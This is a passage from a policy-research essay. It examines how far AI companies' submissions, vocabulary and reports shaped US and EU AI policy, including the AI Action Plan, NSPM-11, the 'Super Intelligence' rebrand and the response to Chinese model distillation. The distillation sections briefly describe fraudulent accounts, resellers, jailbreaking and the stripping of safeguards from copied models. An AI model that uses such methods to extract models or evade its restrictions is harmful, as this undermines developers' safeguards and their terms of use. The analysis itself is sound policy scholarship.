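| Model testing | Anthropic: government testing, and compulsory testing by developers if serious risks emerge. Microsoft: enough money for the federal standards institute | 605 | Government evaluation of national security risks, with no duty on developers to test |
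| Power for data centres | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and many others: more energy infrastructure | 1,129 | A stronger grid and faster permits |
| Securing the labs | Anthropic: a government partnership to improve security at frontier labs. General Catalyst Institute: protection from corporate espionage | 721 (all security) | Cooperation between agencies and developers against hackers and insiders |

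Power for data centres is the clearest match but the least informative. Nearly a quarter of the recommendations in IFP's database concerned infrastructure. If Anthropic had never written to the White House, officials would still have heard the same request from Amazon, Microsoft and many smaller organisations. The same is true of each of the other organisations, so the match can't show that any one company influenced officials. The companies together could still have had a great deal of influence, if officials would have done less without pressure from the whole industry.

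On chip controls, Defense One (2025) reports that the plan called for "location verification features on advanced AI compute". IFP's database contains requests for such features, but none of the companies that Carvão and colleagues quote asked for them. Whether the plan seems tough also depends on whose requests it is compared with. IAPP thought it went further on export controls than the organisations' comments had, while Anthropic responded by calling strict export controls a crucial next step. The plan also supported open-weight models, which was closer to what Meta wanted than to the restrictions Anthropic requested.

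Model testing looks more promising as a case of company influence, because few large companies stressed safety and Anthropic did. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) singles out the plan's section on federal evaluation of frontier models, which warns that the most powerful systems may soon create new national security risks. But the Commerce Department was already testing models under voluntary agreements made during the Biden administration. Anthropic had asked the government to preserve the institute that did this work, so the plan partly continued an existing policy. The plan omitted the more distinctive part of Anthropic's request, which was to require developers to test their own models if evidence of critical risks emerged.

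Of the four subjects, lab security offers the best case for Anthropic's influence. The company asked for a partnership between government and leading developers, and the plan recommended roughly that. However, IFP also found requests for security standards at frontier labs, and intelligence agencies would already have known that foreign spies steal technology. A draft of the plan from before March would be the most useful evidence. If it had nothing on lab security, the case for Anthropic's influence would be much stronger.

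Matching text can be weak evidence of borrowing even when the request seems rare. True Ventures, a venture capital firm, asked for an "AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center" where organisations could exchange warnings about cyberattacks. Carvão and colleagues present this as something only venture capitalists proposed, and the plan later recommended a centre with the same six-word name. But banks and electricity companies have had "information sharing and analysis centers" for years, so anyone who wanted one for AI would probably have chosen that name. Carvão and colleagues also read only 45 replies closely, and the same proposal may appear in many of the others.

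A better test would compare the plan's text with all 10,068 replies, after removing wording that comes from the January order and the request for information. Researchers could then rank the remaining matches by how few organisations had made the same proposal, and look for each one in internal drafts. The software work would be fairly cheap, but outsiders don't have the drafts.

### Using dates as a test

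Anthropic sent its response to the request for information on 6 March, more than four months before the White House released the plan, so officials could have drawn on it. On the day of the release, Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect Anthropic's response". This could mean that officials used the response or just that they agreed with it. A company also has good reason to stress agreement with an administration whose support it wants. Amazon and Microsoft could have made the same claim about infrastructure.

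Anthropic published a second document, *Build AI in America* (2025), much closer to the plan. It argues that the US needs at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity for AI by 2028. Like the plan, it proposes data centres on federal land and faster environmental reviews. It also proposes new transmission lines. Someone who compared only these two documents might conclude that officials had adopted the company's programme within weeks.

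The report's cover is dated only July 2025. Even if Anthropic published it on July 1, officials had only 22 days to read it before the plan came out. They had a 180-day deadline, set in January, and a plan that gave tasks to so many agencies was probably close to finished by July. A late change was possible, and officials could have seen the report before publication. But a company that knew the plan was due that month had a reason to publish on the same subject then, whether or not it expected to change anything.

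Much of the report was not new, either. Anthropic's March response had already asked for 50 gigawatts of power, according to Covarrubias's (2025) summary, *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*. The July report also cites a paper on AI infrastructure that IFP published in October 2024. If Anthropic influenced the plan's section on power, it more likely did so through the March response or in conversation. The July report could have affected what agencies did next, since the plan left most of the details to them.

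Small differences between versions can help identify a source, because an odd detail or an error is unlikely to appear twice by chance. In March, Anthropic predicted that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027. In July, it expected two gigawatts in 2027 and five in 2028. An official document that gave 2027 for the five gigawatts would point to the March response, and one that gave 2028 would point to the July report or to outside experts with similar forecasts. The plan gives neither forecast.

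### Information without shared wording

A company's comment may influence officials by giving them information they didn't have, even if officials use none of the comment's wording. Scholars worry that companies use "information capture" to control regulators, submitting so much technical material that officials come to depend on the companies.

The public comments on AI proposals that Tran and colleagues examined complicate this view, because businesses supplied relatively little evidence in them. Comments from governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Businesses mostly cited websites, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did.

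Companies may leave some of this work to trade associations, which often represent them. These associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did. A study of only a company's own comment would miss arguments that its association made for it.

Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, as food companies had done in an earlier study of public health. They found no reliable difference between businesses and other commenters. More than half of the 779 commenters cited themselves, but 38 of them made 55% of all self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society organisations and ten were businesses. Officials who want to avoid depending on one source should therefore worry about particular organisations, not only about industry.

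The study can't show whether any of this evidence changed a policy, because many of the proposals had not yet led to regulation. Its category of businesses also covers far more than frontier AI companies. And the number of citations in a comment doesn't reliably indicate how much officials depend on the commenter. Anthropic's forecasts of how much power it will need rest partly on internal research that outsiders can't look up. If officials can't independently estimate such a figure, it could influence them more than a university's comment with fifty footnotes.

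## What does it show when officials use AI companies' vocabulary?

Officials who copy none of a company's sentences may still pick up its vocabulary. A minister who describes future AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" has almost certainly taken the phrase, directly or at second hand, from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. She may also have accepted the ideas behind it, such as that this kind of system is coming soon and will behave more like a population than a tool. Text-matching software doesn't help much with phrases this short, so researchers have to trace them one at a time. Their findings are mostly evidence about officials' beliefs, and they need further evidence to connect those beliefs to a decision.

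### How to trace a phrase

A researcher starts with the earliest use of a phrase she can find and checks how common it was before the company adopted it. She then follows the phrase in date order through company papers, testimony, press coverage and official texts. She also searches for variant spellings, because Amodei wrote "datacenter" but a congressional stenographer might write "data center" and a British stenographer "data centre".

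Counts of how often officials use a company's phrase should be compared with counts from other sources, such as newspapers. Suppose ministers use a phrase 2 times per million words one year and 12 times the next. If newspapers' use also rose sixfold, from 5 to 30, the ministers may just have picked it up from the papers. If newspapers' use stayed at 5, the ministers probably heard the phrase somewhere else, perhaps in company briefings.

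The researcher also has to sort officials' uses of the phrase by purpose. A senator who asks Amodei what he means by "a country of geniuses" is quoting him, possibly to disagree. A minister who tells parliament that one will exist by 2027 is endorsing the idea. If a defence ministry then changes its budget because it expects one, it is acting on the idea. Only this last use bears directly on policy, and even then the ministry might have had other reasons for the change.

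Company witnesses don't count as officials, even though their words appear in the official record of a hearing. A keyword search of transcripts will include what they said unless someone checks who was speaking.

### "A country of geniuses in a datacenter"

Amodei introduced the phrase in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about the good that powerful AI could do. He used it to sum up a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and could run as millions of copies. Most of the essay was about subjects such as medicine, mental health and poverty.

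Within months, Amodei was using the phrase in arguments about national security. In a January 2025 essay on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, he warned that both the United States and China might soon have such "countries", and argued for strict controls on chip exports. In February, after an AI summit in Paris, he compared the technology to a new state appearing on the world stage, possibly by 2026 or 2027. In March, Anthropic made the same forecast in its response to the White House's request for information, describing systems that would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In June, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told the House select committee on China that extremely powerful systems were close, and asked for stronger chip controls.

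In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asked readers to imagine being a national security adviser when a country of 50 million geniuses has just appeared.

All of these statements came from Anthropic, so they are good evidence that the company wanted governments to think of advanced AI as something like a foreign power, but not that any serving official adopted the phrase. To show that an official did, a researcher would need to search hearings, speeches and committee reports and record the official's name, the date and the context. NSPM-11, the June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security, doesn't contain the phrase, but a legal directive is an unlikely place for a metaphor. Until someone finds dated official uses, we can't conclude from the phrase that Anthropic had influence or that it didn't.

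Such a search might also be less useful than it seems. More distinctive phrases identify their author better, but officials are also more likely to put them in quotation marks or avoid them. An official who completely accepts Amodei's forecast can still express it in ordinary words.

### Von der Leyen's forecast

Something like that appears to have happened in Brussels. In May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU budget that AI was expected to approach human reasoning the next year. She said officials had expected this around 2050 when they negotiated the current budget. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, made an access request for the evidence behind her claim and learned that the Commission had relied on statements by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

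More than 70 AI scientists then wrote to von der Leyen asking her to retract the claim, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. They accused her of promoting "AI hype" from technology companies and asked her to seek impartial scientific evidence. Shrishak and Birhane (2025) reported in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that the letter had over 200 signatories by mid-November.

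The Commission did not retract von der Leyen's statement. A spokesperson told RTÉ that it was not predicting human-level AI the next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. The spokesperson added that planning had to stay flexible and that preparing for different scenarios was not the same as guessing the future. The spokesperson's claim is weaker than von der Leyen's, which named a year, although her word "approach" claims less than "reach" would have.

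The access request makes this one of the better-documented cases of company claims reaching a senior official. Von der Leyen made the forecast in her own voice, so it counts as an endorsement, and her audience could not have known that it was based partly on claims by people who sell AI systems and chips. She also used it to argue for a more flexible budget, so it comes close to being a basis for action.

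This evidence still doesn't show that the executives changed EU policy. The Commission had other reasons to want flexibility, since a pandemic and a war had already disrupted the current budget. The budget proposal would probably have been the same without the sentence about AI in the speech. If staff read the executives' forecasts before drafting the speech, they were relying on them, but if they looked for support afterwards, they may have got the idea elsewhere. Some of what chief executives say about the future of AI is also meant for investors or customers, so it isn't clearly an effort to influence a government.

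Shrishak and Birhane, two critics of the Commission, argue that the speculation had already entered policy. They point to the Commission's AI Continent plan of April 2025, which expected the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap in capabilities "towards Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The plan came out a month before the speech, so the speech cannot be put down to one speechwriter's mistake. They also cite Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, who said in a speech of his own that machines now surpass humans in intelligence, and who endorsed Huang in that speech. This is decent evidence that European officials had come to share the companies' outlook. It is much weaker evidence that this outlook led to any particular programme, because Europe might have paid for the same data centres based on a more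 modest forecast.

The forecast's accuracy is a separate question, and AI's rapid progress in 2026 has supported the forecast more than the scientists expected. Whether it was right depends partly on the kind of reasoning, because a model that solves very hard problems may still fail on easy ones.

None of this changes where the Commission got the claim. Even if the scientists were wrong about the pace of AI, they could still be right that a government shouldn't rely on vendors to forecast it. But the rapid progress makes one innocent explanation more plausible. If the evidence for it was strong in early 2025, independent experts might have given von der Leyen a similar forecast, and the executives' statements would have made little difference to what she believed.

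### Where Trump's "Super Intelligence" came from

In autumn 2026, American officials began using the word "superintelligence", which AI companies had used for years. It normally means an intellect far beyond human abilities. The idea is much older than the companies, and the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the current term with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling superintelligence in 2023, and Meta named a laboratory after it in 2025.

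President Trump seems to have arrived at the word differently. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces his choice to July 2025, when he complained at the launch of the AI Action Plan that he disliked the name "artificial anything". That December he tried out "supreme intelligence". On 19 September 2026 he opened an online poll whose options included "Superior", "Extreme" and "Supreme" Intelligence. Three days later he told the United Nations that American documents would use "Super Intelligence", or "SI".

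The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, made this official policy. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, points out that the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever counts as artificial intelligence under an existing section of the US Code. That section covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, which would include a program that recommends films. NSPM-11 uses the same section to define AI, so the order renamed what the memorandum regulates without changing its scope.

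Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" is therefore poor evidence that the government had accepted the companies' forecasts. Euronews' *'Only high I.Q. individuals need apply'* (2026) still called it the "AI Force" on 21 September. By 4 October, Carter was using the new name. A count of official uses of "super intelligence" would show an enormous jump that autumn, but it would mostly measure compliance with the order.

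A company may still have helped choose the name. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) reports that Huang appeared to be "leading the charge" for the new term and had begun calling data centres "super intelligence factories". He had a commercial reason, since public opposition to data centres threatened sales of Nvidia's chips. Trump also wanted to improve the technology's image, so the two could have arrived at the term separately. To credit Huang, a researcher would need to show that he used the term before 22 September and that he or somebody close to him suggested it to Trump. That evidence would not by itself show that he influenced policy.

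Some officials still use the word in its older sense. Representative Ted Lieu said in December that Congress would say "SI" only for a frontier model that had reached or was close to superintelligence, Giella reports. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Federal agencies mostly complied with Trump's order, but the State Department, for example, called one project its flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then used "AI" four times lower on the same page. A keyword search would count Lieu and Trump as using the same vocabulary, even though Lieu was rejecting what Trump meant by it.

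Britain offers a clearer example of officials responding to what companies say. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that Britain was crossing the threshold into "the age of super intelligence". He could have taken that phrase from Trump, the companies or the newspapers, but he then mentioned the "extraordinary predictions" that companies and their employees had made in recent weeks, and said that the government took such warnings extremely seriously.

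This is direct testimony that the warnings reached a cabinet-level minister. It doesn't distinguish the companies' warnings from those of their employees, who sometimes warn the public about their own employers. It also doesn't connect the warnings to a specific decision. Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary", which commits the government to very little.

### The language of NSPM-11

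NSPM-11 is a better place to look for companies' vocabulary, because it gives instructions to the military and intelligence agencies. It requires that the AI they adopt be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This sounds a lot like Anthropic's 2022 announcement that it had raised money to build "steerable, interpretable, robust" AI systems. The memorandum also defines all four adjectives, and the definitions are more useful for tracing sources than the words themselves.

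These definitions are worth comparing with three earlier sources. Two are official: the 2023 framework for managing AI risks from NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, and the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. The third is what AI companies have published about their own models.

| Term | What it means in NSPM-11 | Closest earlier source |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performing as required, without failure, under given conditions | NIST's framework, in nearly the same words |
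| Robustness | Maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances | NIST's framework, in nearly the same words |
| Controllability | Monitoring a system and correcting it when necessary | The Pentagon's principles, which call a similar quality "governable" |
| Steerability | Shaping a system's internal behaviour to pursue given objectives | AI companies, including Anthropic in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023 |
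| Frontier models | No definition | AI companies and researchers in 2023, then the Biden administration's memorandum of 2024 |

NIST took its definitions of reliability and robustness from an international technical standard, so those two words almost certainly didn't come from Anthropic, despite the resemblance to its vocabulary. "Frontier model" spread partly through the companies, four of which founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. But officials had been using the term for years by June 2026, and whoever drafted NSPM-11 could have taken it from the memorandum they were replacing.

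"Steerable" is the term most likely to have been borrowed from industry. It could have reached officials in several ways, including through AI researchers in government or the manuals of products that agencies already used. People who buy a technology tend to learn the seller's words for it, and a month before the memorandum, the Department of War had announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11.

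Officials can also use an AI company's vocabulary against it. When a company calls its model steerable, it usually means that the company and its customers can shape how the model behaves. NSPM-11 doesn't specify whose objectives a steerable system pursues, but the next sentence bars companies from disabling or modifying such systems without approval. With limited exceptions, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Someone who judged influence by vocabulary might count "steerable" as a success for Anthropic, even though the memorandum gives the government more power over its AI suppliers.

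The words that officials left out are informative too. The full title of the Biden-era memorandum, listed in AGORA's database of AI policies as *National Security Memorandum on AI*, ends with "Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence". The word "safety" does not appear in NSPM-11. AI companies were still using the word, so the change probably reflects the politics of the new administration, which had already dropped "safety" from the name of the institute that tests models.

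A passage in NSPM-11 with little distinctive vocabulary is better evidence of possible influence than a shared adjective, because it orders agencies to do something a company had requested and sets a deadline. Anthropic had asked for a lab-security partnership, and the AI Action Plan had recommended one. The memorandum gave agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies, which may include sharing intelligence about threats, helping to vet staff and testing defences together. One purpose is to stop "malicious distillation attacks", a subject on which the companies had been lobbying. The White House text doesn't identify who proposed any of this, and intelligence agencies had their own reasons to protect the labs.

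### When companies borrow from officials

Companies also adopt officials' vocabulary. On 8 May 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, opened by saying that "America has to beat China in the AI race", according to the transcript published by Tech Policy Press. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, then told the committee that its hearing notice "aptly" referred to a race, and that he would talk about how to win it. His testimony, *Winning the AI race*, used the committee's own terms to argue for policies that Microsoft wanted.

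Two months later, the White House introduced its Action Plan by declaring that America was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The committee had used the same theme before Smith spoke, and Trump had called for AI "dominance" in January. The general idea dates back to at least 2017, when Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. A researcher who compared only the testimony and the plan might credit Microsoft with a theme that was already in use.

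Businesspeople have kept using this language, often when they clearly stand to gain from it. At a forum in Washington in March 2026, the investor Keith Rabois said the United States was in an "existential AI race", Fortune (2026) reported. Trae Stephens, a co-founder of the defence company Anduril, warned that China would decide the country's future if Washington and Silicon Valley couldn't work together. Anduril sells weapons to the Pentagon, so it would benefit from that cooperation, though both men may also believe what they said.

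A change of government helps to show whether a company believes its arguments or picks them to suit its audience. If it asks for the same policy before and after an election but changes its reasons to match the winner's slogans, it is probably picking them to suit its audience. Anthropic supported chip controls under both Biden and Trump, and its March 2025 letter to the White House echoed Trump's talk of "dominance". Language about democracy is harder to interpret. In a July 2024 newspaper article, Altman called for a democratic vision of AI to prevail over an authoritarian one, and OpenAI repeated the contrast in its submission to Trump's White House the next year. Since OpenAI kept this argument when the government changed, it probably wasn't just copying whichever administration was in power, though hostility to China was popular with both parties throughout.

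Representatives of AI companies told Lawler anonymously that they planned to use "SI" when meeting the president and working with the federal government, so their motive does not have to be inferred. Others doubted that the term would catch on anywhere else. On 29 September, AI executives signed a voluntary accord called the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", and Elon Musk, speaking at the White House, began to say "AI" and corrected himself. Huang made the same correction on another occasion. According to Hendrix, Musk later said he would rename SpaceX's AI unit from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also used the term on an earnings call, but he is a less clear example because Meta was using "superintelligence" in its branding before Trump proposed the term.

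Here the government influenced the companies, at least in how they talk. The companies presumably hope for something in return, such as a friendlier hearing for their requests, but it isn't obvious that matching an official's language works. In Schiff and Schiff's experiment with state legislators, messages about economic competition got no more engagement than messages about social harms. Unlike those legislators, Trump has threatened to treat people who still say "artificial intelligence" as enemies, Giella reports, so companies may be using his term mainly to avoid offending him.

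## Did AI companies' reports of Chinese model copying shape the US response?

In April 2026, the White House accused foreign groups, mostly in China, of copying American AI models on a large scale. OpenAI and Anthropic had made much the same accusation about two months earlier. The episode suits process tracing, in which a researcher reconstructs a single decision step by step, because the companies, Congress and the White House all put their views in writing within ten weeks. Some of their wording matches, but officials had already been worried about Chinese copying for over a year and could have intelligence agencies investigate it.

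### How distillation works

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. In the simplest version, a developer sends a strong model many prompts, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a think-tank report, describes refinements in which the strong model can write out its reasoning for the weaker one to imitate, remove errors from training data, or grade the weaker model's attempts at hard problems. The copier doesn't need the strong model's weights, so guarding them against hackers doesn't prevent distillation.

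Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and OpenAI offers tools that let customers do the same. The dispute is over distillation without permission. Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China, so Chinese labs that want Claude's answers have to go through resellers, who open accounts under false pretences. This breaks Anthropic's terms of service, but distillation itself is not illegal, as Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out. Officials could therefore have treated the copying as a commercial dispute, but they treated it as a threat to national security, as the companies had described it.

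### From February to April 2026

On 12 February, OpenAI sent the House select committee on China a memo accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, as Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described "industrial-scale campaigns" in which three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

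US Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* on 15 April. The bill would make the government identify foreign companies that copy American models, publish a list of them, and consider adding them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. It would also let the President impose sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 on 22 April, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from another think tank.

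The next day, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4. He wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". On 24 April, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

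### The texts side by side

| | Anthropic, 23 February | House bill, 15 April | NSTM-4, 23 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for the practice | Distillation attacks | Model extraction attacks | Adversarial distillation |
| "Industrial-scale" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scale | About 24,000 accounts, over 16 million exchanges | No figures | "Tens of thousands of proxy accounts" |
| Companies accused | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | None | None |
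| Techniques | Fraudulent accounts, resellers, prompts that draw out reasoning | Fraudulent accounts, resellers | Proxy accounts, jailbreaking |
| Remedies | Shared intelligence, a coordinated response, chip export controls | Shared information, a public list, possible blacklisting and sanctions | Shared information, best practices, unspecified penalties |

The phrase "industrial-scale" is the most visible match, but it is fairly weak evidence. In 2025, the House China committee wrote of "unlawful model distillation techniques", and the AI Action Plan warned of adversaries "free-riding on our innovation and investment". The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* dates the official charge of industrial-scale distillation to April 2026, after the companies' reports. That timing is consistent with officials borrowing the phrase from Anthropic. However,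 people often describe theft as happening "on an industrial scale", so Kratsios's staff could have thought of the phrase themselves. A researcher would have to search speeches, hearings and newspapers from January 2025 onwards before crediting Anthropic with it, and one official use before Anthropic's report would greatly weaken the case.

NSTM-4 may also have borrowed a term from the companies for its full title, "Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models". Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, had used "adversarial distillation" in February, in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). OpenAI, however, may have taken "free-ride" from the government. Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026) notes that NSTM-4 linked its proposals to the Action Plan's line about free-riding, which predates OpenAI's memo by seven months.

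The account numbers are harder to interpret, because "tens of thousands" could be Anthropic's 24,000, rounded, or a separate government count of 60,000. The reference to jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions, isn't in Anthropic's post, so the drafters probably had at least one other source, possibly another company. Anthropic had warned that copied models would lack safeguards against bioweapons and hacking. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Kratsios wrote that copiers could strip out both security protections and the mechanisms that keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". Ideological neutrality was more the Trump administration's concern than Anthropic's.

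The House bill contains the closest match with Anthropic's report, though a search for "industrial-scale" would miss it. A lab that distils a model can look like any other heavy customer, so officials need a way to tell them apart. The bill lets them infer a user's purpose from the volume, structure and timing of the queries, their concentration on particular capabilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, and any correlation with another model's development schedule.

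Anthropic had described all of these signs in February. It wrote that the "volume, structure, and focus" of the prompts set them apart from normal use, and that coordinated accounts had targeted the same narrow capabilities. It had also checked MiniMax's activity against that company's public product roadmap. Any security engineer might check volume or coordination, but a company's development schedule is a less obvious sign to include in a statute. This combination of signs makes it fairly likely that the bill's drafters had read Anthropic's post or talked to somebody who had.

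The companies also had a way to reach the bill's sponsors. Moolenaar chairs the China committee, which had received OpenAI's memo two months earlier. ASIS International reports that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic told the Foreign Affairs Committee about distillation they had detected. If that happened before 15 April, the drafters may have heard about the warning signs directly from the companies.

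Parts of the bill favor companies that sell closed models. Under the bill, a foreign company commits an "extraction attack" if it trains a model on another model's outputs in breach of that model's terms of use. This makes it an "entity of concern" wherever it is based, so a French start-up could qualify. The terms of use that AI companies write would therefore help determine which foreign firms the US government investigates. This benefits the AI companies, but doesn't show that they asked for it.

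### The concern that began with DeepSeek

The government may have been acting on a concern about Chinese copying that predated Anthropic's 2026 report. The concern dated from January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. According to Mahmood's testimony to the House China committee, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026), the White House's AI czar was saying by 29 January 2025 that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's model. That April, the committee concluded that DeepSeek had very likely used unlawful distillation.

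But OpenAI may have helped start the concern. It began raising the issue privately shortly after R1 came out, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), and the Wall Street Journal reported on 29 January 2025 that OpenAI was investigating whether DeepSeek had used its models. If the White House was relying on OpenAI that week, company influence partly caused the officials' older concern, and an investigation that started in February 2026 would miss it. Not all the early evidence came from OpenAI, though. Mahmood notes that V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, often identified itself as ChatGPT. Anyone could see this, although a model might also learn to do it from ChatGPT conversations posted online.

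The older concern doesn't explain why a bill and a memorandum appeared within eight days of each other in April 2026. The companies' reports are one of several possible triggers. Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, with intellectual property theft on the agenda. American companies had also just released models that were much better at hacking, which made copying them seem more dangerous. And DeepSeek was reportedly about to release a major new model, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026).

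Mahmood testified the day after Huizenga introduced the bill, so his testimony can't have shaped the original text. It does show that company claims reached Congress through other people. Mahmood works for the America First Policy Institute, not an AI company, but he quoted both companies' calls for a joint response with government. His figures of 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges came from Anthropic, so a researcher who treated him as a separate source for them would be counting Anthropic twice.

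### Are the companies' claims true?

China rejects the accusations of model copying. Its embassy called the White House's accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. In September, China's Commerce Ministry said that similar charges had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique.

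Other critics accept that copying happens but dispute how the companies describe it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that some independent labs distill because they lack data, and that it isn't a countrywide "industrial-scale" project. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes a large grey market where professors, students and hobbyists, as well as AI labs, buy access to Claude. Some resellers also sell logs of their customers' conversations to model developers. Anthropic said that one network of over 20,000 accounts mixed distillation with unrelated requests, so the number of accounts is a poor measure of how much copying took place.

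The number of exchanges is more informative, and it implies a lot of data. CNAS cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. The dataset used to fine-tune R1 contained an estimated 6.4 billion tokens. But CNAS, which wants the government to act, admits that nobody can measure how much the copying helped. Measuring that would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data.

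The best evidence from outside the companies came later, in November, when Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs to train Chinese ones. This makes the companies' basic claim more credible. It also makes it more plausible that the government could have found out for itself, since some of the evidence was in documents that reporters could read.

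### What the government knew for itself

Kratsios wrote in NSTM-4 that the government "has information" about the campaigns. That information might have come from the companies, though the wording suggests intelligence. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with "relevant authorities", so officials could have written the sentence using only Anthropic's data. That spring, Just Security observed that the debate had so far rested on disclosures by the companies whose models were being copied.

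The State Department's warning the next day is more direct evidence of Anthropic's influence. It covered the three companies that Anthropic had named and apparently no others. Officials had been worried about DeepSeek since 2025 and would have included it anyway. MiniMax's inclusion is better evidence, because much of its prominence in the affair comes from Anthropic's figures, in which it accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%. An intelligence agency might have produced the same list independently, but that is unlikely.

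On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of copying models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI since at least late 2024, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The agencies named the companies on Anthropic's February list and three others: Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. Anthropic had accused Alibaba in a June letter to lawmakers, but it had not accused StepFun or Z.AI in either February or June.

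The advisory is the strongest evidence that the government had its own sources. The agencies judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, something a company can't learn from its customer logs. They also described resellers called "transfer stations", a term used in research on the grey market but not in Anthropic's February post. However, the details of which lab targeted which model may well have come from the four American companies, since they hold most of the records. The agencies also may not have known in April, when Kratsios wrote his memorandum, what they knew in September.

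### What the companies got

The government agreed with much of the companies' account of the problem but adopted only their milder proposals. OpenAI had asked it to work with industry on "norms and best practices" for defending against distillation, and in NSTM-4 the government promised to develop best practices with industry. Anthropic wanted AI companies and officials to coordinate, and the government promised in the same document to help them do so. These requests were easy to meet and resemble what the government already does on cybersecurity, so it might have done the same without being asked.

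NSTM-4 left out Anthropic's argument about chips. Anthropic had argued that the copying strengthened the case for export controls, because labs need advanced chips to distil models at scale, and that people had wrongly taken rapid Chinese progress as proof that the controls didn't work. Anthropic had supported chip controls for years, so its report served an existing campaign as well as describing a new problem. IAPS criticised NSTM-4 for not addressing the connection between copying and chips.

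Penalties were slower to come. In June, Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 told agencies to help protect models from distillation. That month, Huizenga tried to attach his bill to a larger measure through the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Meanwhile, Collins (2026) reported in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* that the White House had decided against putting DeepSeek on the Entity List, to avoid raising tensions with China. Later that month, Anthropic's letter about Alibaba urged the government to "penalize bad behavior". It described a campaign of 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts, larger than the three campaigns in Anthropic's February report combined. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, the government had still not put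 any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October.

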